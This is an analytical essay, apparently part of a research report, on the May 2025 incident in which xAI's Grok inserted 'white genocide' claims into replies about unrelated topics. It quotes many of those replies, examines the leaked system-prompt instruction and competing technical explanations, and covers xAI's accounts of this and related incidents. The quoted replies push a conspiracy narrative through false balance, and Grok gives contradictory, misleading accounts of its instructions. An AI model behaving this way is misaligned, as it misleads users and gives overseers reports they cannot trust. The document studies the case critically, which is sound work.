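The questions varied widely. Ars Technica's *xAI’s Grok suddenly can’t stop bringing up “white genocide” in South Africa* (2025) mentions a request for new insults and questions about politics and baseball. Users also asked about building scaffolding, and one asked Grok to talk like a pirate, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025), which reprints a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, also mentions a selfie of a new haircut and a sheepdog jumping a fence at the Westminster Dog Show.

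Reporters recorded both the question and at least part of Grok's answer for about a dozen replies. Fast Company (2025) has two of the most informative, one about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and one about Max Scherzer, a pitcher for the Toronto Blue Jays. PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) quotes the reply to a question about the television company HBO, and New York Post's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI bot says it ‘appears I was instructed’* (2025) covers a request to put Pope Leo XIV's message of peace in terms of the video game Fortnite. The Express Tribune includes the question "Are we fucked?" Renée DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes Grok's response to a video of a kitten playing with water droplets in a sink.

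The table sorts these replies by how they treated the genocide claim, starting with those that came closest to accepting it.

| Hedge | What the user asked | From Grok's reply | Question answered first? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning to acceptance | "Are we fucked?" | "The facts suggest a failure to address this genocide" | No | The Express Tribune |
| Leaning to acceptance | Where a photo of a grassy landscape was taken | "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted" | Grok said it could not tell | Axios |
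| Leaning to acceptance | A question about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | "I’m instructed to accept white genocide as real" | Unclear | Fast Company |
| Even-handed | "is this true?", under a puppy photo | "I'm skeptical of both sides" | No | Gizmodo |
| Even-handed | "analysis", under a video of a piglet | "evidence of genocide remains inconclusive" | No | Harrison Dupré |
| Even-handed | How often HBO had changed its name | "some claim it’s real" | Yes, briefly | PinkNews |
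| Even-handed | The pope's message in Fortnite terms | "the truth is murky" | Apparently | New York Post |
| Even-handed | Not reported; the post showed a kitten in a sink | The claim was highly contentious (paraphrase) | No | DiResta |
| Denying | Statistics for the baseball player Gunnar Henderson | "part of broader crime, not systemic targeting" | Yes | NZCity |
| Denying | Max Scherzer's salary | "have called this narrative ‘imagined’" | Reports differ | Fast Company |
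| Denying | What Grok was talking about, under the piglet video | "claims of white genocide in South Africa lack evidence" | Yes | Harrison Dupré |
| Not known | "you ok?" | Recent off-topic replies were "not ideal" | Yes | Ars Technica |

Some of these placements are debatable. In the reply about Kennedy, Grok wrote that it had been instructed to accept the genocide as real, and then that the truth "remains murky" and it would need primary evidence. The second part is even-handed on its own, but the first implies that whoever instructs Grok regards the genocide as a fact, so the reply as a whole leans towards acceptance. The two baseball replies count as denials because each ends by saying that farm attacks are ordinary crime, although both also call the claim "debated".

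The table can't show how common each kind of reply was, because journalists picked the funniest or most alarming ones. Its examples suggest that Grok answered questions with a definite subject, such as HBO's names or Henderson's statistics, before bringing up South Africa, but discussed South Africa instead of answering prompts with no subject of their own, such as "is this true?" and "analysis". In a reply that User Mag preserved, Grok wrote that it often brought up the topic when asked "is this true". The candle joke shows that this did not happen every time.

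Grok sometimes wrote as if the user's post had been about South Africa. A user asked who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet in a photo of him at a basketball game. Grok replied that the post "discusses South African politics", which had nothing to do with Chalamet. The Atlantic found no mention of South Africa or politics in the photo or the post. When asked about a video in which Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, discussed a budget bill, Grok replied that the context mentioned "Kill the Boer" but no specific legislation, when the reverse was true.

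The replies that ignored the question would be easier to dismiss. Someone who asks about a puppy and reads about farm murders can tell that Grok has malfunctioned. The HBO reply was less obviously faulty because it began by answering the user's question, which gave the reader some reason to assume that the next sentences were useful too.

### A reply that leaned to acceptance

Under the landscape photo, Grok first wrote that the image was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate" and that it could not identify the place. It then turned to the "broader topic implied", although neither the photo nor the question implied one.

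Grok's first statements about farm attacks were defensible. The attacks are "real and brutal", as Grok said, and some people do say that the attackers choose white victims for racial reasons. Grok also acknowledged that crime affects every race. But it added that distrust of mainstream denials "is warranted", without attributing that view to anyone. It also said that courts and the media "often downplay racial angles", while "voices like Musk highlight ongoing concerns".

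The passages that Axios quotes contain neither the word "genocide" nor any murder figures. They mention the song "Kill the Boer", present Musk as a source worth hearing and give readers a reason to ignore the other side. That reason seems the most harmful part, because someone who believes that courts and newspapers hide racial motives will discount a court ruling or a newspaper's murder statistics before seeing them. Grok ended by saying that it did not support "exaggerated claims", but it didn't say which claims were exaggerated.

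Grok had noted that the photo probably had no connection to South Africa, so the reader cannot explain the remark as a misreading of the picture. If the reader assumes that Grok is cooperating, the most likely remaining explanation is that the attacks are urgent enough to mention anyway.

The "Are we fucked?" reply went further. Grok presented the genocide as an established fact that society had failed to address, and as a sign of "a broader systemic collapse". It then wrote that it remained skeptical, which hardly fits with what came before. The subject was not completely out of place here, since the question invites gloomy thoughts about the state of the world, but many other gloomy subjects would also have fit.

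### An even-handed reply

The reply under the puppy photo, which Gizmodo saved as a screenshot, reads like a short encyclopedia entry. Two sentences present the case made by the claim's supporters: the campaign group AfriForum reports "over 4,000" farm murders since 1994, and the song and political rhetoric add to tensions. The next two cover official data and the courts. They cite police reports of "lower numbers, like 12 murders in late 2024" and experts who say that the motive is often robbery. The reply ends by expressing skepticism of both sides.

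Whether or not the two numbers are accurate, they are misleading together. One is a total for about thirty years and the other covers a few months, but Grok presented the second as a lower estimate of the same thing. Over three decades, 4,000 murders would be around 130 a year. If "late 2024" means the last three months, 12 murders would be a rate of 48 a year, close to the roughly 56 in the newspaper data. The gap between the annual rates is much smaller than the gap between 4,000 and 12, but most people reading a reply about a puppy presumably would not work this out, and they are more likely to remember the 4,000.

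The claim's supporters deserved Grok's skepticism more than the mainstream did. Grok wrote that the mainstream "can downplay real fears" and that the claim's supporters "lack solid proof". The first criticism is about tone, and the second is about whether the claim is true. Someone could accept both and conclude that there is no genocide, but Grok's conclusion was that "the truth here remains unclear". This false balance misleads readers about the evidence, even though most of the sentences only report who says what.

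The reply also had the form of a fact-check. A user had asked whether something was true, and Grok began by calling the white genocide claim "highly contested". Nobody in the thread had made that claim. The only claims there were that it was National Pet Day and that the puppy, Holly, had sharp teeth. Someone who saw the reply without reading the thread closely might reasonably have thought that the white genocide claim was circulating and that Grok had investigated it and found it unresolved.

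On the same Wednesday, when a user asked Grok about the claim, it answered that no credible evidence supported it. People who asked about South Africa could therefore get a firmer and more accurate account of the claim than people who asked about something unrelated, such as a pet.

### A denying reply, accurate and out of place

The reply about Scherzer's salary is the best test of whether the hedge was the problem. In the text Fast Company published, Grok wrote that the claim of white genocide was "highly debated", that groups such as AfriForum reported high murder rates and cited "Kill the Boer", and that South African courts and officials had rejected the claim. It also mentioned "a 2025 ruling", evidently the February 2025 judgment in the dispute over Grantland Bray's will.

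Nearly all of that is right. AfriForum does make those arguments, and the judge did call the white genocide "imagined". Grok conflated the ruling with a separate point, that farm attacks are part of general crime. The judge had not examined that point, but police data and academic research support it. The reply would have been acceptable if a student had asked for a two-sentence summary of the controversy. Its main weakness is the phrase "highly debated", which describes how much people argue but not how one-sided the evidence is.

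The user asked about a baseball player's pay. Fast Company reports that Grok seemingly ignored the question, while Quartz reports that it partly answered before changing the subject, and DiResta also suggests that it confirmed the salary. They may be describing different replies in the same thread. Either way, the user learned of a claim of white genocide in South Africa, of an organisation called AfriForum that backs it, and of a song called "Kill the Boer". The result was better than under the puppy photo because the user also learned that a court had rejected the claim.

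The reply about Henderson was similar. A baseball account had tagged Grok under a video of a home run to get the player's season statistics. About four minutes later Grok gave them, then added a passage on the "South African context". It said that the courts treat the song as protected speech and that official data "shows" farm attacks to be part of broader crime. "Shows" is stronger than "suggests", which Grok used under the piglet video, and is the better word here. A fact-checker who went through the passage sentence by sentence would find little to correct and would miss the reply's fault, which was bringing up South Africa in answer to a question about baseball.

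The replies that survive in more than fragments repeat the same few elements. Almost all of them mention the song "Kill the Boer", and several name the campaign group AfriForum, even where the hedging differs. Ars Technica also found replies that pointed readers to Genocide Watch, an organisation that campaigns against genocide. Murder figures are less common. The replies usually give the supporters' case first, then the official view after a "however" or a "but".

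### Apologies that repeated the topic

Some users objected. One, who had asked for an analysis of the piglet video, pointed out that it was about a pig, and Grok replied that "the video is indeed about a pig, not white genocide." The reply then continued "On that topic" and returned to South Africa for several more sentences, which Harrison Dupré reprints.

This second reply was more accurate than the first. Grok had originally called the evidence for genocide "inconclusive" and said it was skeptical of both sides. After the complaint, it wrote that the claims "lack evidence" and that farm attacks affect all races. The user had said nothing about South Africa that could have changed the assessment. The reply ended with the oddly cautious phrase "no genocide is confirmed", but it is the only one in the table that rejects the claim in Grok's own voice, without attributing the rejection to courts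 or data. It also gave reasons, and denials with reasons held up best in the experiments. However, a user had to complain to get this denial, and it brought up the subject again.

When a user asked "you ok?", Grok replied that it was "functioning fine" and that its recent off-topic replies about white genocide and "Kill the Boer" were "not ideal". The reply included two more sentences on those subjects before a promise to stay on topic, according to Ars Technica. In the Scherzer thread, Grok posted an apology after a user objected, then brought up South Africa again.

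In another exchange, Grok wrote, "I'm not going erratic," and attributed its focus on white genocide to "concerns about farm attacks, which some view as racially motivated". This is worse than a failed apology, because Grok told readers outright that the attacks were worrying enough to justify the attention. If the doctor in the clinic had been asked about the contaminated water and said that people were concerned about it, the patient would have taken the rumour more seriously.

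Grok can hardly avoid naming white genocide when a user asks why it keeps talking about it. It didn't need to mention the subject in reply to the piglet complaint or "you ok?", where an apology and an answer to the original question would have been enough.

### How many replies there were

Ars Technica searched Grok's replies for "genocide" or "Boer" and found "dozens if not hundreds" of responses to unrelated questions. NBC News reviewed several days of Grok's posts and counted more than 20 such replies, according to The Daily Beast. TechCrunch also reported dozens, in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

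These estimates are compatible because each counts only the replies that somebody found. A keyword search wrongly includes replies to people who were asking about South Africa, so someone has to read the threads and sort them. It also misses replies such as the one about Chalamet, which referred to South African politics but used neither search term in the part The Atlantic quotes.

Later bulk collections of Grok's posts cannot fill the gap. Bobek and colleagues' random sample leaves out any exchange whose question or reply was no longer available. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, assembled more than a million posts from March to early October 2025. For most months, including May, they collected up to 300 conversations in each six-hour period, or 1,200 a day. They warn of survivorship bias, because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them.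 They publish only post IDs, so anyone who rebuilds the dataset has to fetch the text from X and cannot recover posts the company has deleted.

The true number could be far higher than the press estimates. In late August 2025, users were calling on Grok about a million times a day. If traffic in May was a tenth of that, and the fault lasted half a day and affected one reply in a hundred, Grok would have posted about 500 of these replies. The traffic and failure rate are guesses, and the failure rate may be much too low, since one of the three tests Gizmodo described produced a South Africa reply. Three tests are far too few to estimate a rate, and outsiders can no longer run more. An exact count would have to come from xAI's records.

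## 14 and 15 May 2025: the instruction Grok disclosed and other explanations

On 14 May, people who had seen Grok's South Africa replies began asking it what had caused them. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got the most detailed answer, a short text that Grok presented as part of its system prompt. If the text is genuine, whoever wrote it told Grok to raise the subject of "white genocide" and to hedge when doing so.

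### The text and the replies

Tufekci posted a screenshot of the exchange on X. In it, Grok gave what it called "the verbatim instruction I received as part of my system prompt", according to Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer*. Grok also said the instruction dated from that Wednesday, according to Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. Tufekci herself pointed out that Grok might have hallucinated the text, generating a plausible instruction that it had never received.

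The text begins with an instruction for Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" when it responds to queries, including by treating farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. This closely matches the reply about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., in which Grok mentioned an instruction to accept the genocide as real. Thompson (2025) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* that Grok also said in that reply that it was to treat the chant as "racially motivated".

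This part of the text would also explain why almost every surviving reply mentions the song, which someone summarising the evidence on farm murders could easily leave out. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), a same-day commentary on the replies, includes an extreme case. A user asked Grok to solve a treasure-hunt riddle in verse that mentioned surfers, a ruin and a shovel, and Grok answered that the riddle seemed to point to "Kill the Boer".

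The next instruction in the text is to "Acknowledge the complexity of the issue", and many replies did little else. The one about HBO called the truth complex, and the one about the pope called it murky. A stock answer that Grok gave several users, which VentureBeat reprinted, ended with "Nuance matters here."

The instruction Grok disclosed also required it to ask for more primary data while doubting mainstream accounts that dismiss the claim. Grok asked for primary evidence in the Kennedy reply. Its reply about Max Scherzer's salary warned that official denials "can downplay real issues" and ended by asking for "more impartial data". Its reply under the puppy photo made the same complaint about mainstream sources.

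Grok's ordinary instructions may also explain this match, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. According to TechYes, the prompt that xAI published after the incident includes instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If those lines were already in place on 14 May, Grok would probably have disputed mainstream sources on South Africa without a special instruction. They could also explain a reply from the same week in which Grok questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this reply was a side effect of the South Africa instruction, but the usual prompt is an equally plausible cause.

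The replies match the alleged instruction least well on its central demand. Few of the known replies accepted the genocide as real, and some rejected it. The reply under the kitten video sounded even-handed in paraphrase, but according to the text in SiliconANGLE (2025), Grok began it by saying that the claim "lacks credible evidence". The alleged instruction therefore fits Grok's topic and hedging better than it fits Grok's conclusions.

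If the text Tufekci obtained from Grok is genuine, Grok had been told to note the complexity, so its cautious replies are not evidence that it resisted its instructions. Grok suggested otherwise in an answer on X that VentureBeat reprinted, writing that its programming to remain sceptical had led it to note the complexity "despite the instruction". Grok gave both accounts on the same Wednesday, and at least one of them is misleading about where the hedge came from.

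### Whether the rule was meant for every question

Tufekci thought somebody wanted Grok to accept the claim when people asked about South Africa, but mistakenly wrote the rule for queries in general, so it also applied to questions about HBO. Jen Golbeck, a University of Maryland professor who had received one of the replies, made a similar guess in an interview that Cheddar carried. She thought someone had hard-coded the response and "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often" than intended. UnHerd describes a milder theory from social media, in which a developer noticed a rise in questions about white genocide and added a rule to present the topic as controversial without dismissing it.

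The main objection to this reading is the text itself, which includes the instruction to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". Anybody who wrote that had thought about unrelated questions and wanted the subject in the answers. Nothing in the text suggests that "unrelated" meant only questions about South Africa that have nothing to do with farm attacks, though that is conceivable.

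So Tufekci's reading works only if Grok got that clause wrong, which it may well have. Grok could read posts on X, where people were complaining about off-topic replies, and a model that makes up an instruction to explain those replies is likely to include a clause about unrelated questions.

A narrow rule could also have affected unrelated replies without any such clause, because the system prompt accompanies every request. Language models are not good at ignoring irrelevant text. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested chat assistants that store facts about their users. The memory systems retrieved many entries even for unrelated questions, and the models gave these entries disproportionate attention and worked them into their answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models inserted irrelevant details from a user's profile into factual answers,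 and that Google's Gemini models were more prone to this than OpenAI's. Neither study tested operators' instructions or Grok, but a model replying in a baseball thread would similarly have to ignore a rule about South Africa.

The replies give some evidence for both explanations. Grok explained the joke about candles normally, and it tended to drop the user's question when the question had no subject of its own. A narrow rule that sometimes affected other answers would produce this inconsistency. The HBO reply looks more like the result of the disputed clause, because Grok finished answering the question and then began a new paragraph with "Regarding 'white genocide' in South Africa".

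If the instruction was meant only for questions about South Africa and was applied more widely by mistake, whoever wrote it was trying to slant the answers to those questions. If someone deliberately included the clause about unrelated questions, they were attempting salience injection, which means making a model raise a chosen subject when the user's question gives no reason to. Either would be a serious misuse of a chatbot that people rely on to settle disputes, but only salience injection was an attempt to put the subject in front of people who had shown no interest in it.

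### Why Grok's word is weak evidence

A model can often repeat its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of the text it is working from. It can also invent a convincing prompt, and the two look the same to the person asking. Grok had even less information when people asked about its training, of which it has no record it can consult, or about its replies to other users, which it could learn about mainly by reading posts about itself.

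When Grok told an X user that Musk might have influenced the instruction, it cited a post by another X user. It also cited a newspaper page dated 25 March for a sentence about the controversy over its May replies. CNBC Africa reports that Grok's first answers to CNBC also referred to X posts and press reports about its behaviour. Journalists who quoted such answers as a confession were therefore sometimes repeating other people's suspicions.

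The answers also depended on when and how people asked. The table lists six of them.

| When | Who asked | Grok's explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | An X user | Its creators had instructed it to address the genocide and the chant as real and racially motivated | VentureBeat |
| Wednesday | CNN | "failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic" | SiliconANGLE |
| Wednesday | CNBC | Signs of "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data" | CNBC Africa |
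| By Thursday morning | Fortune | An instruction from xAI had "conflicted with my core design" | Nolan and Smith |
| Thursday | CNBC | "No, I wasn't programmed" to promote such ideologies | CNBC Africa |
| Thursday | Straight Arrow News | "a misalignment in my training data" | Straight Arrow News |

Nolan and Smith (2025), *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, give the fullest version. Grok told them that the instruction had overridden its usual attention to relevance. At about the same time, it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. An order to mention a claim need not be an order to promote it, so this denial doesn't rule out an instruction, but a reader would take it to mean that there had been none. *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* (Straight Arrow News, 2025) reports a third explanation from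 Grok, that training had given certain instructions the wrong weight.

Contradictions like these can arise without a cover-up. Models generate text partly at random, so a model can give different accounts of itself in response to the same question, as Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) explains. Chatbots also tend to go along with the answer a question suggests, as with "Did someone program you to do this?"

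Grok's explanations from 15 May are weaker evidence than those from 14 May. The replies had stopped by then, so if an instruction had caused them, someone had presumably removed it and Grok could no longer copy from it. Tufekci's screenshot was also circulating on X. Grok told Fortune that xAI had directed it to "accept the narrative", a phrase that appears in the screenshot and that Grok could have taken from there.

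The Kennedy reply is better evidence than any of these because the user hadn't asked about instructions, so a leading question can't explain why Grok mentioned them. The Atlantic also noted that some of the off-topic replies mentioned being "instructed". Thompson was right that an especially vivid hallucination could not be ruled out, but it would be an odd coincidence for Grok to invent an order that explained its behaviour so well.

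Grok was also able to tell the truth about its prompt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an xAI statement that the company deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. In February 2025, X users had already discovered that a change to the prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as major spreaders of misinformation, and xAI confirmed it, according to Platformer.

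So an instruction roughly like the one Tufekci posted probably existed, though its exact wording is much less certain. It would have been a stronger test if several people had asked Grok for its prompt in fresh conversations, without mentioning South Africa. A model that is copying its prompt should give nearly the same text each time, while invented versions would differ. Outsiders can't run that test now that the instruction is gone.

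### Prompt, training or steering

Within a day, three technical explanations were circulating: someone could have edited the system prompt, trained the model on new examples, or changed its internal workings directly. The Atlantic raised a fourth possibility, that Grok was picking up the subject from posts on X, where Musk and others were discussing it. How the replies started, stopped and read would probably differ depending on the cause.

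| Explanation | Onset | Repair | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | With the first requests after the edit | As soon as someone restores the old text | Recurring phrases and talking points, perhaps a mention of instructions |
| Fine-tuning that overgeneralised | When the retrained model goes live, after some preparation | Quick only if the company returns to an older version | A habit spread through the answers, with no reason to mention instructions |
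| Steering of internal features | When someone turns the feature up, after finding it | When someone turns it back down | The subject merges into the answer |
| Live posts on X | Gradual, as discussion grows | Gradual, as discussion fades | Whatever users are posting |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that if xAI had fine-tuned Grok, the model had overfitted, applying a newly learned pattern far too widely. OpenAI later documented a roughly similar case, in which its models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That training had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, "Nerdy" answers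 made up 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to other styles.

The goblin references built up gradually over several generations of models, with no clear starting date, whereas Grok's replies appeared and vanished within a day. Deliberate fine-tuning could look more sudden, since users notice it only when the new model goes live, and a company that has kept the old model can switch back quickly. But fine-tuning gives a model no text to refer to, so it doesn't explain the Kennedy reply well.

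The case for steering rests on a demonstration from 2024. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which they called features, that corresponded to particular concepts. One feature became active whenever the model encountered a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers increased that feature's activity and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that they changed the activity inside the model as it produced its answers, without using a system prompt or fine-tuning.

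The altered model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Kellogg thought this resembled Grok's behavior so strongly that there was "no other reasonable explanation", and estimated that somebody could set up such a change in a day or two. Riedl also mentioned this possibility, and said that nobody makes such a change by accident.

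The wording of Grok's replies is evidence against steering. Golden Gate Claude worked the bridge into its answers. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison recounts asking it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour. Grok's reply about HBO instead answered the question correctly and then changed the subject. The riddle reply fits steering better, because Grok did find South Africa in the riddle. Turning up a concept would make Grok dwell on South Africa, but reply after reply also cited the same song, gave the supporters' case and then the courts' view, and ended by doubting both. Steering wouldn't easily explain these shared details, which look like items from a written brief.

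Live posts on X are the least likely cause. The incident prompted a great many posts about Grok and white genocide. If such posts had caused the replies, the replies should have become more common on Wednesday afternoon, but they stopped.

The remaining explanation is the system prompt. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that somebody was probably putting text about white genocide in front of whatever users sent. He argued that a subtler method would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. His point about time is reasonable, though Kellogg's estimate weakens it. But subtler methods don't always affect only relevant questions, since both the goblins and Golden Gate Claude's bridge turned up in answers to unrelated ones.

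Later tests support Guzdial's conclusion. Foulds, Feldman and Pan report in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers got similar replies by starting their prompts with a short instruction always to regard the claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". The tests show that a prompt edit would have been enough to produce the replies, though not that one took place. On Thursday, xAI itself attributed the incident to a change to the prompt.

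Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested a variation. He doubted that the text Tufekci obtained was real, but thought Grok had pieced together roughly what happened. In his version, the instruction went to a separate model that read the thread and searched the web, then passed Grok a "Post Analysis" that users never saw. Landymore reports that Fraser pointed to several answers in which Grok mentioned such an analysis.

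This would explain why Grok sometimes described a post, such as the one about Timothée Chalamet, as if it were about South Africa. The descriptions didn't fit the posts, but Grok could have been accurately describing an analysis supplied with them. The prompt xAI later published also includes a statement that results from an earlier step "are NOT your beliefs", so Grok apparently did use material prepared by another process. Fraser's explanation would still involve a prompt edit, but to a different model's prompt, and the effect would start and stop just as quickly.

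The evidence favours a prompt edit of one kind or the other, but it does not show that the prompt was xAI's only way to influence Grok. In tests from April, The Decoder found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI might also be using other controls.

### How an order to assert becomes a hedge

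Grok could have hedged even if nobody had told it to acknowledge complexity. A language model produces its reply piece by piece, and both the text in its context and the tendencies it acquired in training influence each piece. Grok normally rejected the genocide claim. In March, when Musk posted that a major South African party was promoting white genocide, Grok called his assertions "inaccurate" and "misleading", according to The Atlantic. An instruction to accept the claim as real conflicted with that tendency.

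If Grok's usual prompt resembled the one xAI later published, its instructions on scepticism and neutrality were reasons not to assert an unsupported claim, but its line about mainstream authority was also a reason not to accept the standard rebuttal. A model given all these instructions can easily end up "skeptical of both sides", as Grok was in its reply under the puppy photo. Riedl told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that contradict other instructions.

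The demand to bring up South Africa was also easier to meet than the demand to accept the claim. Grok could mention the subject without saying anything false, and would only have to break its habit of sticking to the question. Calling the genocide real would contradict most of what it had learned about the subject. By writing "some claim it's real", Grok could bring up South Africa as ordered and give the claim some space without endorsing it. The instruction would then produce a hedged mention whether or not its author wanted one.

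The Kennedy reply shows the conflict unusually clearly. Grok presented the instruction's conclusion as something it had been told, then wrote "Yet, I must clarify" and gave its own conclusion, that it needed more evidence.

In other replies, the same conflict led to different answers, ranging from accepting the claim to denying it. Some of this variation is chance, and some may come from the question, since a gloomy question makes a gloomy answer more likely.

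An experiment could show how much of the hedging came from the instruction. Researchers would give the same model the alleged instruction with and without the words about complexity, ask it unrelated questions many times, and count how often it hedged under each version. The text that Foulds and colleagues quote doesn't contain those words, yet it produced replies like Grok's. This suggests that Grok didn't need to be told to hedge, although their article doesn't say how strongly those replies were hedged.

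## 15 May 2025 and after: xAI's "unauthorized modification" account

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer. Late on Thursday 15 May it posted an explanation on X, blaming an "unauthorized modification" to the @grok account's prompt. The outside evidence already pointed to a prompt edit. But xAI did not publish the edit, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the text that Grok gave Tufekci.

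### The statement and its gaps

In the statement, reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI dated the change to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on Wednesday 14 May. It said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's "internal policies and core values". xAI also said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, and that it had investigated thoroughly.

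The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed. The reprinted text doesn't mention undoing the unauthorized change, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed it.

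xAI's statement never mentioned South Africa or white genocide, so someone who had missed the replies could not have learned from it what they were about. The company also left out the wording of the instruction, which would have shown whether somebody had told Grok to accept the claim, to hedge, or both. It did not name whoever made the change or give a motive. It did not estimate how many of these replies Grok had posted, or mention that most of them had since disappeared.

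xAI also did not explain why the change affected questions about baseball and puppies. Its phrase "a specific response on a political topic" fits two possibilities. It sounds like a rule for questions about that topic, which would fit Tufekci's theory that whoever made the change wrote a narrow rule badly. The Independent quotes her as saying that the person "messed up the first four words". But the phrase could also describe an order to bring up South Africa in every answer.

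Many news reports were more definite than xAI about who made the change. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed it to "an employee at xAI", and WSVN's headline was *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. xAI's promise to restrict its employees suggests that one of them did it, but the company never quite said so, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out. Grok used the phrase "rogue employee" in a reply on X, but it had no special access to xAI's investigation.

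### Procedure and intent

"Unauthorized" means that somebody changed the prompt without the approval that xAI's rules required. xAI's statement would be accurate whatever the person's motive. VentureBeat suggested a political stunt, a disgruntled employee making a statement, or an experiment that went wrong. Gizmodo raised the possibility that workers had seen Grok contradict Musk about the roadside crosses and wanted to bias it in his favour.

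Approval wouldn't have made the instruction harmless. If a reviewer had approved a rule to mention white genocide in every reply, the people asking about baseball would have received the same answers. xAI also said that the change violated its core values, but readers can't assess that judgement about content without seeing the instruction.

It is also unclear whether "unauthorized" could apply to an edit by the company's owner. Under a strict review process, an edit by Musk that skipped review would be as unauthorized as anyone else's, though few people would call it that. When Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee, Grok replied that he was the boss and "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". That argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what happened.

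### The explanations of February and July

Three months earlier, xAI had blamed an employee for another prompt edit. X users had found an instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. According to him, the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

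The February account was easier to check than the one in May because users had read the instruction themselves. Babuschkin took the discovery as a sign that the system was working. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the same prompt included an order never to display it. Babuschkin said the order was only meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. The Decoder also reported that reviewers had missed the edit before a larger update went live. If so, the review failed in February, whereas in May somebody bypassed it.

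In July, xAI gave a much more detailed explanation for a worse incident, in which Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the incident to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update affected code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that handles a request before the model does. In a statement copied in *Groks instructies*, xAI said that the update was active for 16 hours and that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

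xAI then looked for the responsible instructions with ablation tests. In such a test, researchers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the unwanted behaviour goes away. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the remaining one told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

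Outsiders could not repeat those tests on the system xAI was running, but they could give a similar model the three lines and a hateful thread and see what it wrote. The May statement includes nothing they could test this way.

| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Users had already read it | Not disclosed | xAI quoted three lines |
| Person blamed | An unnamed employee, formerly at OpenAI | Nobody explicitly | Nobody |
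| Motive given | The employee thought it would help | None | None; xAI blamed outdated code |
| Failure of review | Reviewers reportedly missed the edit | Somebody circumvented the review | Not explained |

xAI could have quoted the May instruction too. It may have wanted to protect an employee from harassment, but that is a reason to withhold a name and hardly a reason to withhold the sentence that the employee wrote. The word "unauthorized" has nevertheless stuck, and Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, even apply it to the July incident, which xAI had blamed on its own update.

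### The dispute over responsibility

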